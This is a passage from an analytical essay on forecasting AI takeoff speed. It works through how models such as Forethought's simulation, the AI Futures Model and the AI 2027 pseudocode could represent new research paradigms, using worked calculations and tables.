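| Raised ceiling and reset r | The distance to the ceiling and the returns to research | The date, the new ceiling and the new r |
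| Arrival rate tied to exploration | Whether and when a discovery happens | A base rate, its response to research effort, and the effects of the discovery |

### Corrections outside the model

Forecasters already adjust model outputs by hand. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. In the AI Futures Project's post on the model, Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%. He makes the larger correction mainly to account for automated hardware research and wider economic automation, which the model leaves out. He also moves the date by which he is 90% confident of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085.

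A correction like this can allow for mistakes that nobody has identified. The team's previous model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown flaws. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. This is only one case, and it concerns a date rather than the speed of takeoff.

An adjusted probability doesn't specify a mechanism. If a forecaster adds five percentage points for a possible new paradigm, nobody can work out from that number what AI would be like three months after the discovery, or which observations should change the adjustment.

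Weighting several models makes the disagreement more visible. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 70% to Forethought's model, 20% to a model of a brain-like learner and 10% to a model in which deep learning stalls. If the other two put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at 80% and zero, against Forethought's 20%, the combined chance is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.30

Slightly more than half of that 30% comes from the brain-like learner, so the result depends heavily on a guessed weight. Each model also keeps its own paradigm throughout, so none of the simulations begins with language models that help discover their replacement. Ordinary progress barely affects the weights, because a model in which the new paradigm arrives in 2032 and one in which it never arrives can make identical predictions for 2027.

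### A yearly chance of a new slope

A more explicit approach is to include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of METR's trend. Kokotajlo raises this idea in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, but only as a question among his reasons for being nervous about relying on the trend, and he proposes no numbers.

The simplest way to model a paradigm change uses two numbers, the yearly probability of the change and the new rate of progress. Suppose AI needs 15 more doublings in task length to reach some milestone, and each doubling takes four months, so the milestone is five years away. Then add a 10% chance each year of a paradigm that cuts the doubling time to two months. There is a 59% chance that no new paradigm arrives during the five years and the date stays the same. If one arrives after a year, the remaining 12 doublings take two years instead of four, and AI reaches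 the milestone after three years. If it arrives after four years, it saves only six months. The same approach can represent a paradigm running out, with a chance that the doubling time rises to eight months.

A change of slope suits a paradigm that starts at about the level of the old one and then improves faster, as the ceramic superconductors did. It works less well for forecasting takeoff, because a slope over time combines growth in compute, growth in research effort and the usefulness of each. A takeoff model has to separate these factors to work out what happens when AI takes over research.

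In the AI Futures Model, task length has little direct effect on the results once AI reaches the automated-coder milestone. Adding Kokotajlo's term to the task-length trend would therefore change when takeoff begins but capture little of the new paradigm's effect during takeoff. To model that effect, a forecaster would also need to change how quickly research taste improves or how quickly better ideas become harder to find.

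### Experiments with random gains

*Pseudocode for the model*, an unsigned working draft from the *AI 2027* forecasters, instead models progress as the result of individual experiments. The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own design, programming, running and analysis times, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. The simulation draws all these values from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large.

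Ten research teams work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at once. When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the simulation multiplies algorithmic efficiency by the experiment's gain. That raises effective compute, and a hand-written schedule converts the increase into faster design, programming and analysis. Experiments take just as long to run, so even a team with very fast AI researchers has to wait for them to finish.

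The draft represents research taste as a number, T. A team picks T experiments at random from the pool and runs the one with the largest expected gain relative to the working time it needs. A team with a taste of 1 therefore chooses at random. If we ignore differences in working time, a team with a taste of 100 has almost a two-in-three chance of considering at least one of the best 100 experiments, but only a 1% chance of considering the best one. As taste improves, it speeds up refinement well before it makes the rarest discovery likely.

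This rule assumes that a team can estimate an experiment's gain before running it. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) argues that AI's value to research depends on whether good ideas follow a pattern. If each idea's quality is an independent random draw, researchers can only find the good ideas by testing them, so AI can't help. If the ideas have some underlying structure, AI could help a great deal. The draft draws each experiment's gain independently but still lets teams compare the gains in advance. That is plausible for a variation on a familiar training method, but much less so for a new kind of system, where researchers have no similar results to learn from.

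In this simulation, an unusually large gain is a jump in S that multiplies all earlier gains and leaves the remaining experiments unchanged. The draft's notes suggest a more realistic model, in which a later discovery can make an earlier improvement more valuable, partly replace it or make it obsolete. Suppose, for example, that past research made software 1,000 times as efficient, with a factor of 50 from refining one architecture and 20 from better data. Researchers then find a new architecture that is 200 times as efficient as the original, unrefined one. If the simulation multiplies the gains, total efficiency rises to 200,000 times the starting level. If the new architecture makes the old refinements useless but keeps the benefit of the data, the total is 200 × 20 = 4,000, only four times the previous level.

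The notes guess that allowing for this might fit history better, but suggest that it may be best to build the simpler version first.

### One discovery in Forethought's simulation

A new paradigm can have very different effects on a forecast, depending on which part of the model it changes. Forethought's simulation is a good place to compare them, because it consists of one short calculation repeated for each doubling of software:

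next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is λα. With Forethought's median values, p is 0.3, r starts at 1.2 and the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days.

Software has recently doubled four times a year and accounted for half of all progress, so a year of progress is equivalent to eight doublings. Forethought's median ceiling, 11 years of progress away, is therefore 88 doublings away, and r falls by 1.2/88 after each one. The earlier run with a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away used 36 doublings because those were doublings of training efficiency, not of S.

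Without a new paradigm, software doubles 16 times in the first five months, and r falls to just below 1. Suppose researchers make a major discovery at that point. The table shows what happens if the discovery changes different parts of the model. It also includes a case in which the existing paradigm starts to run out instead. The figures count partial doublings.

| What happens after 16 doublings | Doublings in 12 months, on the old scale | Years of progress in 12 months | Years of progress in 24 months |
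|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.5 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Software jumps by 10 doublings, same ceiling | 39.9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Software jumps by 10 doublings, and so does the ceiling | 45.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| r returns to 1.2, with the ceiling again 88 doublings away | 45.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Each later doubling is worth three old ones | 74.5 | 9.3 | 14 |
| Each later doubling is worth ten old ones | 211 | 26 | 41 |
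| Only 10 more doublings are possible | 26 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If a discovery moves software ahead by ten doublings at once but leaves its ceiling where it is, most of the lead disappears within two years. Software skips the work of those doublings but is also closer to its ceiling, so r falls immediately from 0.98 to 0.85 and later progress is slower. The lead shrinks to 4.4 doublings after seven months and about 1.3 after two years. If the discovery also raises the ceiling by ten doublings, the full lead remains.

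Changing the value of a doubling has a much larger effect. In these two cases, software still doubles about 19.5 more times by the end of the year, as it would have without the discovery. In the table, each of these doublings counts as three or ten old ones, as in Davidson's example of a paradigm with a larger exponent.

Both cases leave out the extra feedback. AI that gains three times as much ability from each doubling should also get better at research more quickly. If each new doubling counts as three doublings of research labour, and improvements get harder to find at the same rate per new doubling, each doubling at first takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The first ten doublings after the discovery would then take less than one month instead of three months. The 9.3 and 26 years in the table could therefore be far too low.

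When each new doubling is worth ten old ones, progress also passes the original ceiling of 88 doublings about two months after the discovery. The result of 26 years makes sense only if the ceiling limits the number of new doublings rather than their equivalent in old ones.

So the same discovery, in the same month, produces from 5 to 26 years of progress in a year, depending on which parameter the modeler changes to represent it. Two forecasters could agree on when a paradigm shift will happen and still disagree fivefold about its effect, because one treats it as a jump in software and the other as a change in what software improvements are worth.

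The calculation also assumes that developers can use the discovery immediately, but a new kind of system would probably need training from scratch. If training stopped all other progress for a month, the case in which each doubling is worth three would give 8.6 years of progress instead of 9.3. A month's delay therefore matters much less than the choice between parameters, though a delay of several months could use up most of the year.

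### When the current paradigm stops yielding

In the last row of the table, software can double only ten more times after month five. All ten doublings still happen within the year, but the last takes more than two and a half months. The total of 3.3 years is higher than the three years in Forethought's main forecast, because so much of the progress comes early. Over two years the difference is much larger, since software stops at 26 doublings instead of reaching about 47. A paradigm that had only ten doublings left when AI first automated research would give at most 1.25 years of progress.

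Cunningham and colleagues allow for this kind of slowdown by letting the strength of the feedback change over time, so progress can accelerate for a while and then fade. Neglected parts of training can become bottlenecks, and some improvements also have low limits. If a company's code uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the speed of that code, however good it becomes at programming.

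They estimate the strength of the current feedback loop by multiplying three quantities:

strength = return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. For the product to exceed 1, research productivity would then have to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point on the index.

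The recent figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, when the company's best models had gained about 16 points since February 2025. That is a productivity gain of roughly 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect research to keep becoming more responsive to capability, so the loop could still cross the threshold soon.

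A one-time jump in algorithmic efficiency doesn't appear in this formula, because the condition depends on how strongly each quantity responds to the others, not on their levels. A jump could still affect the condition indirectly, if those responses changed as AI became more capable. But a new paradigm that raised the index by 11.5 points instead of 6.5 for the same increase in effective compute would bring the strength to 1, even if research productivity still rose by only 9% per point.

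Cunningham and colleagues discuss such a discovery but leave it out of their equations. They think AI might become very good at measurable optimization while remaining less useful for major breakthroughs, such as systems that learn efficiently in new environments. They also suggest that AI built only to improve benchmark scores might accidentally make a broader discovery, like an algorithm that lets a model keep updating its parameters after release.

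Some early evidence suggests that gains from automated refinement run out quickly. In a METR experiment cited in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found easy improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, and their returns fell much faster than the returns to human labour. The paper compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. A more capable robot could reach higher branches, so each new generation of models might bring a burst of progress and then another plateau. A forecaster could represent this with a separate ceiling for each generation, without assuming a change of paradigm.

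One experiment on a small model is weak evidence about a whole company's research, and the estimate of the loop's strength is also rough. METR (2026), a research note by two of the paper's authors, describes their calibration as "very loose". It discusses several reasons why an acceleration might fade but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and it can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

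### Letting research effort set the date

So far, the forecaster has chosen the date of the discovery. A more complete model would make it random, with a probability that depends on how much effort goes into looking for new kinds of system. One simple form is

arrival rate = base rate × (exploration effort)^θ

where today's effort counts as 1 and θ determines how much extra effort helps. At a constant arrival rate, the chance of at least one discovery in a year is 1 − e^(−arrival rate).

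Nobody has measured the base rate. If it is 2% a year and automation raises exploration effort 900-fold (the same as the increase in research labour that defines ASARA), the result depends almost entirely on θ.

| θ | What it assumes | Arrival rate per year | Chance of a discovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI doesn't help the search | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.3 | Extra labour helps exploration as much as it helps refinement in Forethought's model | 0.15 | 14% |
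| 0.5 | Moderately better returns | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 | Discoveries rise in proportion to labour | 18 | Practically 100% |

Byrnes, who expects people to make the key discovery, would set θ close to zero. Kokotajlo's view that automated research will soon bring paradigm shifts requires a higher base rate or a higher θ. Karnofsky's suggestion that researchers look for alternatives when progress slows would need another term, such as a share of effort devoted to exploration that rises as r falls.

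A better paradigm has more effect if it is discovered earlier, because there is more time left to use it. In Forethought's simulation, a discovery that makes each later doubling worth three old ones gives 13.3 years of progress if it comes at the start of the year, 9.3 if it comes after five months and 5.6 if it comes after about ten months. A forecast should therefore report the spread of results over many simulated dates, because using only the average date would hide the runs with an early discovery and the runs with none.

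Exploration also takes resources away from refinement. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its researchers and experiment compute to exploration. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, refinement slows to 0.8^0.6, or about 87% of its previous pace. Without a discovery, the company makes about 4.1 years of progress in the year instead of 4.4. A 14% chance of a discovery that makes later doublings three times as valuable adds about 0.6 years on average, which more than makes up for the slower refinement. A 2% chance adds less than 0.1 years, which doesn't make up for it within the year. Whether a company would explore therefore depends on the same unknown θ and on how far ahead it plans.

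### Too many unknowns for the data

A fairly complete version of this model needs a base rate, θ, the size of any jump, a new value per doubling, a new r, a new ceiling and a delay for retraining. Even if researchers knew everything about the switch to transformers, they couldn't use that one case to estimate how much such discoveries vary.

These quantities may also change together. A young paradigm might be far from its ceiling, so its improvements would be easy to find and r would be high. It might also perform worse at first than a mature one. If a forecaster draws each value independently, some simulations will combine a mature system's performance with a new system's easy improvements. That combination is possible, but it would produce many of the most extreme results, so the forecaster needs a reason to think it is common.

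Forethought's model has a similar problem, even with far fewer unknowns. It draws r and p separately for each simulation, so a higher p also implies that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Forethought defends this by saying that its best evidence is about r, which researchers can estimate from past growth in research and software. A paradigm that doesn't exist yet has no such record to constrain the combination of parameters.

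Even good data might not be enough to tell which kind of change happened. In the simulation, three different changes each give 5.7 years of progress after 12 months: a ten-doubling jump with a raised ceiling, a reset of r, and a discovery that makes each later doubling worth 1.5 old ones. Someone who saw only that total couldn't tell them apart. After another year, the jump gives about 57 doublings in total, the reset about 63, and the discovery about 62, so the last two would still be hard to tell apart.

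The faster growth in METR's trend since 2024 presents the same difficulty with real data. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo considers whether it is the start of a curve that eventually shoots upwards. He leans towards explaining it by the temporary increase in reinforcement learning, partly because other benchmarks sped up too, and nobody expects those to follow such a curve. A forecaster could also model the speedup as a new paradigm that arrived in 2024. All three explanations fit the past data but imply very different growth over the next few years.

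An adjustable paradigm term can explain almost any surprise after the event. If progress speeds up, the forecaster can say that a new paradigm arrived, and if it slows down, that the old one stopped producing gains. A long period without a visible shift is also weak evidence against the term. A model with a 5% yearly chance of a visible shift gives a 60% probability to ten years without one, so ten such years would reduce its odds relative to a model with no shifts by only 40%.

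Forecasters can limit this freedom by publishing the arrival rate, the range of effects and the measurements that would count as a shift, and not changing them afterward. They could also fit the model to data from before 2017 and check what probability it would have given to a change as large as the transformer. Training runs of old and new methods at several scales, like those of Gundlach and colleagues, would be even more useful. They can distinguish a change in the value of compute from a one-time gain, which a trend in benchmark scores usually can't do.

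### Keeping the simple model

These difficulties are a good reason to keep a model without paradigm changes for many purposes. If the chance of a new paradigm is 2% a year, forecasters can usually leave it out of a forecast for the next year or two. The simple model has few parameters, and researchers can estimate some of them from existing records. Its failures are also easier to see, because the forecaster can't explain them away with a well-timed discovery.

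A forecaster who cares about very fast takeoffs can learn a lot by improving the existing model before adding a new paradigm to it. Forethought tested a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before it can automate research fully, with a higher starting r and a more distant ceiling to match the earlier start. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rose from 17% to 32%.

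By contrast, Kokotajlo thinks that disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the value of particular parameters. The worked example supports his view for the extreme outcomes, since changing the value of a doubling moved the result much further than a jump did. A forecaster who leaves out new paradigms because they are hard to calibrate is in effect guessing that their probability is zero.

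A practical compromise is to publish the simple forecast as conditional on the current paradigm and add a few separate runs, each with a stated change. Anyone who doubts an assumption can then change that run without changing the main forecast. Forethought's online tool is enough for some of these runs. To reproduce the reset in the table, a reader can take the first five months from an ordinary run, then start a second run with an r of 1.2, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years away. The second run needs an initial speed-up of about 10.7 instead of 8, because software is doubling every 0.28 months by then.
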